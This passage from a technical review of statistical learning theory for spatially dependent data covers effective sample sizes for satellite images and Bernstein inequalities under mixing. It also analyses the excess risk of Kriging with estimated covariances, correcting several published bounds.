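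Young fitted north–south and east–west ranges to eight radar tiles from the Sentinel-1 satellites. The ratio of the longer to the shorter range varied from 1.0 to 8.2 and was highest at Chesapeake Bay, where the range was 73 pixels along the shoreline and 9 across it. Fits along only two axes can miss diagonal structure. If that shoreline ran at 45° to the grid, both fitted ranges would be about 12.6 pixels, so the field would look isotropic and n²/(r₁r₂) would be four times too large.

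The other extension is to scenes made up of several regions, each stationary with its own range and independent of the rest. Let region k contain nₖ² pixels, a share wₖ = nₖ²/n² of the image. The expected loss now differs between regions, so Young takes the area-weighted average risk as the target. Thinning each region separately leaves about mₖ = nₖ²/rₖ² sites in it, ignoring logarithms. In Hoeffding's inequality for the weighted average, Σ wₖ²/mₖ takes the place of 1/m, which gives

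n_eff = 1 / Σₖ (wₖ²/mₖ) = n⁴ / Σₖ nₖ²rₖ².

The effective sample size is n² divided by the area-weighted mean of the squared ranges. In a scene that is half cropland (r = 40) and half forest (r = 5), that mean is (1,600 + 25)/2 = 812.5, so a million pixels have an effective sample size of 1,231. The forest alone has an effective sample size of 20,000, and the cropland only about 312. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the cropland, and because the cropland counts for half of the scene average, the effective sample size of the whole scene is about four times 312. Using an average range of 22 pixels in n²/r² would give 2,066, which is 68% too high.

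However, a semi-variogram fitted to a whole scene does not generally give the average range. Young divided six tiles by land cover, and the stratified formula gave a larger effective sample size than the global one in five of them. The ratio of stratified to global ranged from 0.4 to 5.2. In two tiles the global range was longer than the range within any single land cover, probably because jumps between classes, such as from water to crops, add a large-scale pattern. That pattern matters if new images will have a different layout of land cover, but not if the regions are fixed, as in the theorem. The fits are also unstable. For the Colorado tile with the ratio of 5.2, Young gives a global range of 28.2 pixels in this comparison but 14.3 in his main table. Using the shorter range would reduce the ratio to about 1.3.

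### Simulated images

To check the scaling with r, Young simulated images of 500 × 500 pixels with six independent spectral bands and exponential correlation. A pixel's label is 1 if a fixed weighted sum of its bands, plus independent noise, is positive. Because of the noise, even the best classifier mislabels about 15% of pixels. For each r, he trained a logistic regression on one image, measured its error on a second, independent image, and repeated this 800 times. If the mean error is p, the error measured on N independent pixels has variance p(1 − p)/N, so he estimated the effective sample size as p(1 − p) divided by the observed variance.

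The estimates fell with r at a slope of −1.78 on logarithmic axes, compared with a theoretical slope of −2, and their level differed from n²/r² by roughly a factor of ten. Repeating the measurement for r ≥ 3 gave slopes of −1.85 for two classes, −1.87 for four equal classes, and −1.88 for four classes with one covering 70% of the image.

Young attributes both the flatter slope and the offset to the logarithms in his theorem. But those logarithms come from the coupling argument, and the variance of the measured error doesn't contain them. A direct calculation explains the results better. The chance of an error depends on a pixel's distance from the decision boundary, which is spatially correlated, while the label noise is not. Expanding the covariance between two errors in powers of the field's correlation gives approximately

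n_eff ≈ n² / (0.8 + 0.12r²).

The constant 0.8 comes mostly from the independent part of the errors and flattens the curve at short ranges. A straight line fitted to this formula for r between 3 and 80, with an allowance for the image's border, has a slope between −1.8 and −1.9. At long ranges the formula gives about eight times n²/r². The simulation therefore supports the scaling, but n²/r² considerably understates how precisely a classifier's error can be estimated from such an image.

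### Forty-three satellite tiles

Young then analysed 43 tiles of about 500 × 500 pixels from seven regions of the United States: 25 from Landsat 8, 10 from Sentinel-2 and 8 from Sentinel-1. He estimated a range r̂ for each tile by fitting an exponential semi-variogram to a vegetation index, or to radar backscatter for Sentinel-1. He trained a logistic regression on the left third of each tile, left a gap of r̂ pixels, and used the model to classify the land cover in the rest.

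There was only one image of each place, so Young estimated the variance of the error with a *block bootstrap*. This divides the test area into blocks of b × b pixels, draws blocks at random with replacement to form an artificial test set, and records how much the error varies over 500 such sets. With b = r̂, the effective sample sizes ranged from 91 to 11,915, for test sets of 112,000 to 158,000 pixels. As b increased, the effective sample sizes fell at slopes of −1.6 to −1.9, which Young takes as support for n²/r².

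But the block size itself produces much of this decline. A test area of T pixels contains T/b² blocks. If all the pixels in a block are right or wrong together, the bootstrap gives an effective sample size of T/b². If errors are independent, it gives about T whatever the block size. A slope near −2 in b therefore shows only that errors are still correlated over a distance b. The range r does not change along such a curve. Once b is well above the range of the errors, the curve should level off, and its height there would measure the effective sample size independently of b. Young instead uses the value at b = r̂.

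This choice also prevents the bootstrap from giving fewer than about T/r̂² effective observations, even if the true number is lower, because a block's error rate lies between 0 and 1 and so its variance cannot exceed p(1 − p). Comparing the tiles is more informative, since r̂ comes from the imagery and not from the classifier's errors. If n²/r² predicted the effective sample size up to a constant factor, the last column below would be roughly constant.

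| Tile in Young's data | r̂ (pixels) | Test pixels T | Bootstrap n_eff | T/r̂² | n_eff ÷ (T/r̂²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, Landsat 8 | 5.6 | 149,865 | 11,915 | 4,779 | 2.5 |
| Arizona, Sentinel-1 | 11.4 | 156,978 | 1,898 | 1,208 | 1.6 |
| Arizona, Sentinel-2 | 28.6 | 148,716 | 373 | 182 | 2.1 |
| Arizona, Landsat 8 | 43.3 | 141,135 | 4,269 | 75 | 57 |
| Georgia, Sentinel-2 | 101.7 | 112,440 | 91 | 11 | 8.4 |

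Over all 43 tiles the ratio runs from 1.6 to 57. The vegetation index has a longer range in the Arizona Landsat tile than in the Sentinel-2 tile from the same state, yet the Landsat tile has eleven times the effective sample size, so the index's range is a poor guide to how far errors are correlated. The lowest effective sample size, 91, was estimated from only about eleven blocks, too few for a reliable variance. The ranges are uncertain too. For one Iowa radar tile, the isotropic fit gave 11.9 pixels and the two directional fits gave 75 each, which changes n²/r² by a factor of 39. The tiles show that the pixel count greatly overstates the information in a test set, but they are weak evidence for the exact formula.

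### When errors fall faster

Young's worst case has nearly random labels. With clearer labels, or with squared loss, excess risk can fall faster than 1/√N. The usual tool for proving this is *Bernstein's inequality*. For N independent variables with mean zero, variance σ² and absolute values up to B,

P( average ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −Nε² / (2σ² + 2Bε/3) ).

When σ is small, this is much stronger than Hoeffding's inequality. In the analysis of ERM, the relevant variable is the difference between the losses of a predictor f and the best predictor. As f improves, the two predictors agree more often and the variance of the difference shrinks. If the expected squared difference is at most Vε^ϑ, where ε is the excess risk and ϑ is between 0 and 1, then setting the deviation √(Vε^ϑ/N) equal to ε gives an excess risk of order (V/N)^(1/(2−ϑ)). The rate in N is 1/√N for ϑ = 0 and 1/N for ϑ = 1.

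Bounded squared loss has ϑ = 1. The patch scene also has ϑ = 1 for any fixed γ, with V = 1/(2γ), because the two losses differ only on the vectors that f gets wrong. For example, if 10% of patches have wrong labels, the excess risk is of order d/N instead of √(d/N). This faster rate doesn't apply to the lower bound, where γ shrinks as N grows.

Hang and Steinwart (2015), in *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems*, extend the inequality to stationary sequences that are *C-mixing*. Unlike φ-mixing, C-mixing limits only the effect of the past on averages of suitably regular functions of a later observation, and this weaker condition admits many chaotic systems with no randomness after the starting point. If the coefficient at lag k is at most c·exp(−bk^κ), then for large enough N

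P( average ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −Nε² / (8(log N)^(2/κ) (σ² + Bε/3)) ).

This is weaker than the result for independent data by a constant factor and a power of log N. Hang and Steinwart use it to derive an *oracle inequality* for regularised ERM, which minimises the training loss plus a complexity penalty. An oracle inequality compares the learned predictor with the one an analyst would choose if the true law were known. For support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, a standard method of this kind, the resulting rates for squared loss come arbitrarily close to the best possible rates for independent data.

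Hang, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes*, put several kinds of mixing into one form. For ERM over M predictors, with R° the lowest risk of any predictor at all, they show that with high probability

R(f̂) − R° ≤ 4 min (R(f) − R°) + 4 (c(τ + log M)/N_eff)^(1/(2−ϑ)) + c′τ/N_eff,

where the minimum is over the class, c and c′ are constants, and the failure probability is proportional to exp(−τ). The leading factor of 4 matters. If the best predictor in the class is five percentage points worse than the ideal one, the inequality allows the learned predictor to be twenty points worse, however large the sample.

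The effective sample size N_eff is N for φ-mixing sequences with summable √φ(k), N/log N for Markov chains with exponentially decaying α, and N/(log N)² for other sequences whose α decays at least exponentially. These expressions describe growth with N, and the range of dependence affects only the constants they omit. The inequality that Hang and colleagues use for φ-mixing multiplies σ² by 32 Σₖ √φ(k), where Bernstein's multiplies it by 2. If φ(k) = exp(−k/20), the sum is 39.5, and a million observations give the same leading term as about 1,600 independent ones.

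All of these results are for sequences. Valenzuela-Domínguez, Krebs and Franke (2017), in *A Bernstein Inequality For Spatial Lattice Processes*, prove a version for grids of any dimension. They need only α-mixing, because they bound the covariances between exponentials of block sums and so avoid the coupling that requires β. For an n × n image with exponentially decaying α, their result becomes

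P( |average| ≥ ε ) ≤ A₁ exp( −A₂n²ε² / (σ² + B² + Bε n^(4/3)(log n)²) ),

with constants A₁ and A₂ that depend on the mixing rate. The B² removes the benefit of a small variance. It appears because the proof bounds the covariance between two sites by 12B²α, regardless of σ. Hang and colleagues use a covariance inequality that retains most of the dependence on σ, and a similar step might help here.

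The last term in the denominator is a greater obstacle. At ε = 1/n it is of order n^(1/3)(log n)², far more than σ² + B². The smallest deviation that the inequality can rule out is therefore of order (log n)²/n^(2/3), whereas Hoeffding's inequality on a thinned grid achieves r log n/n. In one dimension the same formula loses only a logarithmic factor. The inequality still helps prove that estimators converge, and *Orthogonal Series Estimates on Strong Spatial Mixing Data* (2016) applies it to regression. For a fast rate on an image, it is better to thin first and apply the ordinary Bernstein inequality to the nearly independent sites, which replaces N with the small number m.

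Variance-based bounds can also avoid reducing the sample size in the main term. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, point out that dividing the sample size by the block length k is right only if each observation appears k times, as in a one-dimensional version of Young's patches. Bernstein's inequality for blocks depends on the variance of a block's sum, divided by k. If each observation has variance σ², this quantity is kσ² for k copies of one observation but σ² for k independent observations.

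For squared loss and β-mixing sequences, Ziemann and colleagues prove bounds whose leading term contains only this variance. The bounds cover classes that include linear regression and many smooth functions. In bounded linear regression with d inputs, if the noise has mean zero given the past and present inputs, the squared error is of order d/N with the full N, even when the inputs are strongly correlated. As in the majority vote, repeated inputs are informative because each comes with fresh noise. The bound applies only once the sample exceeds about k²d observations. If the same condition held for an image with blocks of 146 × 146 pixels, the image would have to be more than 21,000 pixels wide even for d = 1.

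### Neural networks

For deep networks trained on mixing sequences, the published rates are close to those for independent data. *A general framework for deep learning* (2025) gives the same rate for φ-mixing as for independent observations, and a rate that differs only by powers of log N for exponential α-mixing. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) uses the same effective sample sizes when the inputs follow different distributions in training and in use.

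Theorems of this kind usually concern the network that minimises the training loss, which nobody knows how to compute. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) instead analyses networks whose weights all come from gradient descent. The network has far more weights than observations and consists of many small parallel subnetworks. If the regression function has smoothness p and d inputs, and the data are exponentially β-mixing, the expected squared error is at most of order N^(−2p/(2p+d)+ε) for any ε > 0. This is essentially the best possible rate for independent data. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d\*, the same bound holds with d\* in place of d.

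The theorem applies to sequences but not to fields. Its mixing coefficient measures the dependence between the whole past and one observation s steps later. In an image read row by row, the pixel directly above the current one came n steps earlier. The past therefore still contains an immediate neighbour when s = n, and the coefficient does not decay at the rate the theorem needs. One could apply the theorem to a thinned grid, but m would then replace N. In the theorem, the test point is also independent of the training data, so the result concerns prediction in a new realisation.

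The networks are also far larger than any used in practice. Even for a single input and p = 1, the conditions require the number of subnetworks to grow faster than N^106. The theorem shows that gradient descent can achieve the rate with a network of polynomial size, but it doesn't explain the performance of the networks people train.

Some work treats spatial data directly. *Dense ReLU Neural Networks for Temporal-spatial Model* (2024) gives finite-sample rates for regression with dependence in both time and space. In *A Subsampling Based Neural Network for Spatial Data*, Thakur (2024) proves that a two-layer network is consistent for data on a grid, and applies it to estimating monthly temperatures in US cities from a satellite image. Thakur found no earlier asymptotic analysis of neural network regression for such data. The consistency result is itself asymptotic, so it does not bound the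 error for an image of a given size.

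## Kriging with an estimated covariance function

Thinning an image discards the pairs of nearby observations, which are the most useful for filling in a map. If the retained pixels are 146 apart and the correlation range is 20, as in the worked example, even the closest pair has a correlation of only 0.0007. The thinned sample therefore contains almost no information about how similar adjacent pixels are, whereas the full image has nearly two million adjacent pairs. Thinning pairs of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels would still discard nearly all of these pairs.

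Kriging uses spatial dependence to make predictions, so the analyst has to estimate that dependence. The best linear prediction depends on the field's distribution only through its mean and covariances. In an isotropic field, the covariances form a single curve, c(h), where h is distance, and every pair of observations helps to estimate a point on it. Small errors in the curve do little harm because the excess risk grows with the square of the error in the weights. This approach requires many assumptions about the field.

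### The optimal weights

Suppose that the field has mean zero and that the analyst observes its values X₁, …, X_d at d sites. (From here on, d counts sites and is not a VC dimension.) The aim is to predict the value Xₛ at another site s by a weighted sum ΛᵀX, where Λ is a vector of d weights. Write Σ for the d × d matrix of covariances among the observations and cₛ for the vector of their covariances with Xₛ. Expanding the square gives the risk:

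R(Λ) = E[(ΛᵀX − Xₛ)²] = c(0) − 2Λᵀcₛ + ΛᵀΣΛ.

If Σ is positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the observations with non-zero weights has positive variance, then Σ has an inverse. Let Λ\* = Σ⁻¹cₛ, so that cₛ = ΣΛ\*. Completing the square gives

R(Λ) = c(0) − cₛᵀΣ⁻¹cₛ + (Λ − Λ\*)ᵀΣ(Λ − Λ\*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Λ = Λ\*. The optimal weights are therefore Σ⁻¹cₛ, and the minimum risk is c(0) − cₛᵀΣ⁻¹cₛ. This is *simple Kriging*, which assumes a known mean. *Ordinary Kriging* allows for an unknown constant mean by requiring the weights to sum to one.

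The inverse matrix reduces the weight given to redundant observations. Suppose the field has variance 1 and the target has covariance 0.6 with each of two observed values. If those two values are uncorrelated, each gets a weight of 0.6 and the minimum risk is 0.28. If their correlation is 0.9, each gets a weight of 0.32 and the minimum risk is 0.62, only slightly below the 0.64 for one value alone. Kriging also reproduces the data exactly. When s is an observed site, cₛ is a column of Σ, so that site gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.

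None of this requires a Gaussian field. *Kriging Beyond Gaussianity* (2026) notes that simple Kriging is the best *linear* predictor for any field whose mean and covariance are known. For a Gaussian field it is also the conditional mean, which no predictor can beat. For other fields a non-linear predictor may do better, but the paper proves that for certain transformed Gaussian fields this advantage disappears as the observations in a fixed region become denser.

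The formula closely resembles *kernel ridge regression*, a standard machine learning method. Given inputs z₁, …, z_N with outputs Y₁, …, Y_N, the method fits a flexible function by minimising squared error plus a penalty of strength η. The prediction at a new input z is

Yᵀ(K + ηI)⁻¹κ(z),

where the *kernel* is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, the matrix K contains the scores for all pairs of training inputs, and κ(z) contains the scores between those inputs and z. Replacing K with Σ, κ(z) with cₛ and η with zero gives the Kriging prediction. If the measurements carry independent noise of variance η, their covariance matrix is Σ + ηI, and the penalty term reappears. Scheuerer, Schaback and Schlather (2011), in *Interpolation of Spatial Data*, likewise describe Kriging as mathematically equivalent to kernel interpolation, though the two methods rest on very different modelling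 assumptions.

The learning theory for kernel ridge regression does not carry over easily to Kriging. In kernel ridge regression the analyst chooses the kernel, and the usual bounds assume N independent input-output examples. The kernel in Kriging is an unknown property of the field, and there may be no example of the prediction task because nobody has measured the value at s. If the field is stationary, the analyst can estimate the missing covariances from pairs of observed sites.

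### One map to learn from, another to predict

In the final version of their paper, Siviero and colleagues observe the first of their two independent realisations on a regular grid of N = (1 + 2^J)² sites in the unit square, for some whole number J, and use it only to estimate c(h). The estimate ĉ(h) is the product of the values at two sites, averaged over all pairs of grid sites a distance h apart. For a distance that does not occur on the grid, they use the estimate at the nearest distance that does. They then observe the second realisation at d sites, which may lie anywhere in the square, and predict its value at every other point. The risk is the squared error integrated over the square.

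The separation matters because the risk formula above treats the weights as fixed. If the weights come from an independent map, one can condition on that map and insert the estimated weights Λ̂ into the formula. If they come from the map that the analyst is filling in, they depend on the same values they multiply, and the formula no longer holds. The theorem does not cover the common geostatistical practice of estimating the covariance and interpolating from one set of readings, as one would with Floch's 100 Swiss rainfall stations.

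The theorem has seven assumptions. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical Learning for Spatial Data*, Siviero (2024) charts which assumptions each step of the proof requires.

| Assumption | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. The field has mean zero. | The average product of two values then estimates their covariance. |
| 2. The field is weakly stationary and isotropic. | One curve describes all covariances, and all pairs a distance h apart help to estimate c(h). |
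| 3. The covariance is zero beyond a known distance. | The analyst need not estimate it at the longest distances, where the grid has few pairs. |
| 4. The field is Gaussian with a positive definite covariance function. | The estimates have an explicit distribution, and Σ has an inverse. |
| 5. The spectral density, summed over shifted frequencies, lies between two positive constants. | The eigenvalues of the training grid's covariance matrix stay within fixed limits. |
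| 6. The slope of c(h) is at most D in absolute value. | Using the nearest observed distance causes an error of at most D/(√N − 1). |
| 7. The eigenvalues of Σ lie between ℓ > 0 and u. | Small errors in the estimate of Σ do not become large errors in its inverse. |

The third assumption needs a correction. In the final version of the paper, Siviero and colleagues allow the cut-off to be any known distance below √2, the diagonal of the square, and state that every grid distance below the cut-off occurs in a number of pairs proportional to N. This is false when the cut-off exceeds 1, because two grid sites are exactly 1 apart only if they face each other on opposite edges. There are only 2√N such pairs, or 34 on a grid of 289 sites. The first version required a cut-off below 1, and the statement is correct under that condition.

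To see what the seventh assumption prevents, suppose that two observed values have variance 1 and correlation 0.99, so that ℓ = 0.01. If the target has a covariance of about 0.6 with each, the optimal weights are about 0.3 and 0.3. If those covariances are instead estimated as 0.62 and 0.58, the weights become 2.3 and −1.7, and the risk rises from 0.64 to 0.72. Errors of 0.02 in the covariances change the weights by 2 because the rule uses the small difference between two nearly identical readings to predict the target.

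### The plug-in rule as an empirical risk minimiser

The plug-in rule replaces Σ and cₛ with matrices of estimates, giving Λ̂ = Σ̂⁻¹ĉₛ. One can also insert the same estimates into the risk formula itself:

R̂(Λ) = ĉ(0) − 2Λᵀĉₛ + ΛᵀΣ̂Λ.

If Σ̂ is positive definite, completing the square as before shows that R̂ is smallest at Σ̂⁻¹ĉₛ. The plug-in rule therefore minimises the estimated risk at every target site, and so also minimises the estimated integrated risk. Siviero and colleagues present this as the link between Kriging and statistical learning theory.

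When the target and the d observed sites form a pattern that fits on the training grid, one could apply ordinary ERM by sliding the pattern across the training map, predicting the target's value at each position, and minimising the average squared error. Expanding the squares expresses this loss in terms of averages of products of two values, and each average estimates a covariance. R̂ has the same form, but each average is taken over all pairs at the same distance, whatever their direction or position.

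Pooling makes the individual covariance estimates more precise, but they may no longer be consistent with one another. Suppose that ĉ(0) = 1, ĉ(h) = 0.9 and ĉ(2h) = 0.5, and that the target lies halfway between two observed sites a distance 2h apart. Each site then gets a weight of 0.6, and the estimated risk is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. An average of squared errors cannot be negative, so no random field has these three covariances. If Σ̂ itself has a negative eigenvalue, R̂ has no minimum. Siviero and colleagues prove that this is very unlikely with enough data, and when it does happen they modify Σ̂ to make it positive definite. Siviero reports that the problem never arose in the experiments.

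### From covariance errors to excess risk

Let ε be the largest error in the estimated curve, the supremum of |ĉ(h) − c(h)| over all distances. Tail bounds for Gaussian fields show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ε is at most of order

√(log(4N/δ)/N) + D/(√N − 1).

The rest of the argument is matrix algebra. Every entry of ĉₛ − cₛ is at most ε in absolute value, so the length of this vector is at most √d·ε. Every entry of Σ̂ − Σ is also at most ε, so this matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most dε. For the inverses,

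Σ̂⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹ = Σ̂⁻¹(Σ − Σ̂)Σ⁻¹.

The inverse of Σ has operator norm at most 1/ℓ. If dε is below ℓ/2, every eigenvalue of Σ̂ is at least ℓ/2, so its inverse has operator norm at most 2/ℓ. The difference between the two inverses therefore has operator norm at most 2dε/ℓ².

The error in the weights has one part from the covariance vector and one from the inverse matrix:

Λ̂ − Λ\* = Σ⁻¹(ĉₛ − cₛ) + (Σ̂⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹)ĉₛ.

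The first part is at most √d·ε/ℓ. The second is at most 2dε/ℓ² times the length of ĉₛ, which is of order √d. The error in the weights is therefore of order d^(3/2)ε at all target sites simultaneously.

For the last step, Siviero and colleagues write the excess risk at a site as

(Λ̂ − Λ\*)ᵀΣΛ̂ + Λ\*ᵀΣ(Λ̂ − Λ\*) − 2cₛᵀ(Λ̂ − Λ\*)

and bound the three terms separately. Each is at most a constant times √d times the error in the weights. This gives their theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

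C d² √(log(4N/δ)/N) + C′ d² D/(√N − 1),

where C and C′ depend on the constants in the assumptions but not on d or N. For a fixed number of sites the rate is therefore 1/√N, apart from a logarithm. As Siviero remarks, the same bound holds for the worst target site as well as for the integral over the square.

The theorem requires N to be at least a constant times log(4N/δ), where the constant does not depend on d. This condition is too weak for the proof, which needs dε to be small compared with ℓ to control the inverse of Σ̂. N must therefore be at least of order d² log N.

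### A faster rate from the same weights

Bounding the three terms separately loses a great deal, because they nearly cancel. The completed square gives the excess risk at a site exactly:

R(Λ̂) − R(Λ\*) = (Λ̂ − Λ\*)ᵀΣ(Λ̂ − Λ\*).

For a single observed site with c(0) = 1 and c(h) = 0.6, the optimal weight is 0.6 and its risk is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the estimates are ĉ(0) = 1.1 and ĉ(h) = 0.55, the estimated weight is 0.55/1.1 = 0.5 and its risk is 1 − 2(0.5)(0.6) + 0.25 = 0.65. The excess risk is 0.01, the square of the error in the weight. The three terms in the proof are −0.05, −0.06 and 0.12, which add up to 0.01, but their absolute values add up to 0.23. If the estimated weight were 0.59, the error would be a tenth as large and the excess risk would be a hundredth as large, at 0.0001, but the sum of the absolute values would fall only to about 0.024.

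By the seventh assumption, the excess risk is at most u times the squared length of Λ̂ − Λ\*. The paper's own bound on the weights is of order d^(3/2)√(log N/N), so squaring it gives an excess risk of order

d³ log(N)/N.

For fixed d, this rate is much faster than 1/√N. The new bound has a higher power of d, but it is still smaller, up to constants, whenever d√(log N/N) is small, which the proof already requires to control the inverse of Σ̂.

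One can also reduce the power of d. Rearranging the definitions gives

Σ̂(Λ̂ − Λ\*) = (ĉₛ − cₛ) − (Σ̂ − Σ)Λ\*.

The optimal prediction has variance Λ\*ᵀΣΛ\*, which cannot exceed c(0), so the length of Λ\* is at most √(c(0)/ℓ) regardless of the number of sites. The right-hand side is therefore of order dε, and so is the error in the weights. The excess risk is then of order d² log(N)/N.

The three bounds differ greatly. With ten observed sites, all constants set to 1, and δ and D ignored, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes a training grid of about 17 million sites under the original theorem, about 117,000 under the squared bound, and about 9,100 under the version with d². With N = 289, the size of the grid in the temperature test below, the three bounds are 14, 20 and 2. Even the smallest is useless for a field of variance 1, since predicting the mean everywhere has a risk of 1. The true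 constants could well be larger, because they contain powers of 1/ℓ.

The first version of the paper stated a rate of 1/N, but for a harder problem than the final one. In it, the analyst observes a single map at N sites and uses all of them both to estimate the covariance and to predict. The proof multiplied the squared error in the weights, which it took to be of order log(N)/N, by the sum of the squared observations. That sum is of order N, so the product does not shrink as N grows. The final manuscript separates the two maps and states 1/√N. The abstract of the version published in *TEST* in 2024 gives Siviero and colleagues' rate as 1/n, where n is the number of training sites. A typesetting error probably dropped the root sign, because Siviero's thesis, defended in December 2024, still has 1/√n in its abstract and the slower bound in its theorem. Completing the square recovers the original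 1/N rate for the final set-up, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### The French temperature test

Siviero and colleagues tested the method on French temperatures, using each summer day of 2004 to help fill in the map for the same date in 2005. The data were daily means for 92 pairs of days on a 49 × 49 grid. They estimated the dependence from 289 of the grid points and chose the ten input sites at random. Because the mean temperature was unknown, they used ordinary Kriging with an estimated semi-variogram. They compared this with a parametric method, which assumes that the correlation at distance h is (1 − h/θ)^(3/2) up to a distance θ and zero beyond it.

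The average squared error was 2.944 squared kelvins for the nonparametric method and 2.581 for the parametric one, so typical errors were about 1.7 and 1.6 degrees. The nonparametric errors also varied much more from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1.931 against 0.564. This difference in stability is clearer than the difference of 0.36 between the averages, which is not decisive because the standard error of the nonparametric average would be about 0.20 even if the 92 days were independent, and successive summer days are far from independent. On the error maps, the nonparametric method has rings of high error at a certain distance from the observed sites, probably because its estimated curve is a step function that drops abruptly to zero.

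Siviero and colleagues regard these results as encouraging and as support for their guarantees. The test shows that the method can predict reasonably well when some assumptions fail: the mean is not zero, and temperatures remain correlated across the whole square. But it uses only one grid size, so it provides no evidence about the rate, and it lacks a simple baseline, such as predicting the average of the ten readings everywhere. For the parametric method, the researchers set θ by hand at a value large enough to include almost all the correlations, instead of fitting it to each day's data as is typical.

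Estimating the curve from one day follows the theorem's set-up but is an odd choice for these data, because the weather on 2 June 2004 has no special connection with the weather on 2 June 2005. Averaging the semi-variograms of all 92 days in 2004 would probably have given a steadier estimate, and might have removed much of the nonparametric method's disadvantage.

### Verzelen's earlier bound

In *Adaptive estimation of stationary Gaussian fields*, Verzelen (2009) proved a finite-sample bound on the excess risk of a Kriging rule with estimated weights. Siviero and colleagues, whose paper first appeared thirteen years later, do not cite this result and describe their own bounds as, to the best of their knowledge, the first of this kind.

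Verzelen estimates regression weights rather than the covariance function itself. In a stationary Gaussian field on a grid, the value at any site is a weighted sum of the values at all the other sites, plus an error independent of those values. The weights depend only on the displacement between sites, and they determine the field's covariance matrix up to a scale factor. They are also the Kriging weights for predicting one missing value from the rest of the grid. One can therefore learn them by regressing the value at each site of the observed map on the values at the other sites.

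With N sites there are about N/2 different weights, since opposite displacements have the same weight, but a single map provides only N dependent observations to estimate them from. Verzelen therefore considers a nested series of neighbourhoods, each a set of displacements around the target. For each neighbourhood V, he sets the weights outside it to zero and estimates the rest by least squares. He then chooses the neighbourhood that minimises the average squared prediction error plus a penalty that increases with |V|, the number of sites in V. Without the penalty, the largest neighbourhood would always appear best.

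For a single observed map, his theorem states that a suitable penalty gives

E[excess risk] ≤ L · min over V of ( bias(V) + φ|V|/N ).

Here L is a constant, bias(V) is the excess risk of the best weights that are zero outside V, and φ is the largest eigenvalue of the field's covariance matrix. This is another oracle inequality, with the best neighbourhood as the benchmark. If eight neighbours contain all the useful information about a site, the bias is zero and the bound is 8Lφ/N. If the bias instead falls like exp(−k), where k is the radius of the neighbourhood, a radius of about log N gives a bound of order φ(log N)²/N.

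The factor φ/N is closely related to the effective sample size. Verzelen places the field on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined, so every site has the same covariances with the others. If those covariances are all non-negative, φ is their sum. For the million-pixel image with variance 1, the sum is 2πr², as before, so φ/N is about 1/398 and eight neighbours contribute 8/398, or 0.02, before multiplying by L. This is the same discount as for the field's mean, even though the analyst discards no pixels. The fifth assumption of Siviero and colleagues keeps the corresponding eigenvalue bounded on their training grid however fine the grid becomes, so their rate can contain the full N.

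Verzelen measures excess risk by the completed square, (Λ̂ − Λ\*)ᵀΣ(Λ̂ − Λ\*), taking all the other grid sites as observed. This let him obtain a rate of 1/N for a fixed neighbourhood and fixed φ. His theorem also does not require isotropy or a covariance that vanishes beyond a known distance. But it is narrower in assuming a torus, which is unrealistic for most maps because their western and eastern edges do not meet. It also covers only the prediction of a missing value on the same grid from its neighbours, and gives no guarantee for a point between grid sites or for ten stations scattered across a region.

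Putter and Young, in *On the Effect of Covariance Function Estimation on the Accuracy of Kriging*, studied what happens when estimated weights replace the optimal ones, and called the question important but not very well understood. *On Prediction Properties of Kriging* (2017) bounds the largest error of a Kriging predictor over a whole region, in order to build confidence regions. Siviero and colleagues mention a 2018 finite-sample analysis by Qiao, Hucumenoglu and Pal that assumes many independent copies of the field.

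The later paper's claim to be first is therefore too broad if it refers to finite-sample risk bounds for spatial prediction from one training map. Verzelen had such bounds earlier, and in 2009 he made a similar claim to be first for his oracle inequalities. The later paper's guarantee does seem new for a covariance curve of unspecified form that is estimated from one map and then used to predict a new map at any point from any fixed set of well-separated sites.

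## Concentration of covariance estimates from one Gaussian field

The excess-risk bound for Kriging depends on the largest error in the estimated covariance curve. Siviero and colleagues show that this error is at most about √(log N/N) when the curve is estimated from a single map of N values. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities don't apply directly, because the products of values that make up the estimate are dependent. For a Gaussian field, however, a change of coordinates turns the estimate into a sum of independent terms.

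### Averaging over pairs

For a field with mean zero, the covariance estimate is the average product of the values over all pairs of grid sites a distance h apart:

ĉ(h) = (1/N_h) Σ XᵢXⱼ,

where the sum runs over ordered pairs and N_h is their number. Under stationarity and isotropy every product has expectation c(h), wherever the pair lies and whichever way it points, so the average is unbiased.

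Stationarity alone does not make the average converge to the true covariance. A field that takes the same random value Z at every site is stationary, but ĉ(h) equals Z² at every distance, however large the map. Convergence also requires the products from different parts of the map to be only weakly related. Siviero and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the eigenvalues of the training grid's covariance matrix have a fixed upper limit.

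An accurate average also requires enough pairs. At distance 1 the number of pairs grows only like √N, so the error would shrink only like N^(−1/4) even if the products were independent. At distance √2 every grid has only two pairs, formed by opposite corners. The assumption that the covariance is zero beyond a known cut-off h₁ removes the need for these sparse pairs.

For any fixed cut-off below 1, the number of pairs is proportional to N. If a displacement has components x and y, at least N(1 − |x|)(1 − |y|) ordered pairs have that displacement. Since

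2(1 − |x|)(1 − |y|) = (1 − |x| − |y|)² + 1 − h²,

this number is at least N(1 − h²)/2. The published proof uses a lower bound of about 4N(1 − 2h) instead, which is negative for distances over half the side of the square. The direct count closes that gap.

### A weighted sum of chi-squares

It is easier to start with the semi-variogram, whose estimate is half the average squared difference:

γ̂(h) = (1/(2N_h)) Σ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)².

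Expanding the squares gives a *quadratic form* XᵀRX, where X is the vector of all N training values and R = L/N_h. L is the *Laplacian matrix* of the graph that joins every pair of sites a distance h apart. Its diagonal entry Lᵢᵢ is the number of sites joined to site i, and its off-diagonal entry Lᵢⱼ is −1 if sites i and j are joined and 0 otherwise.

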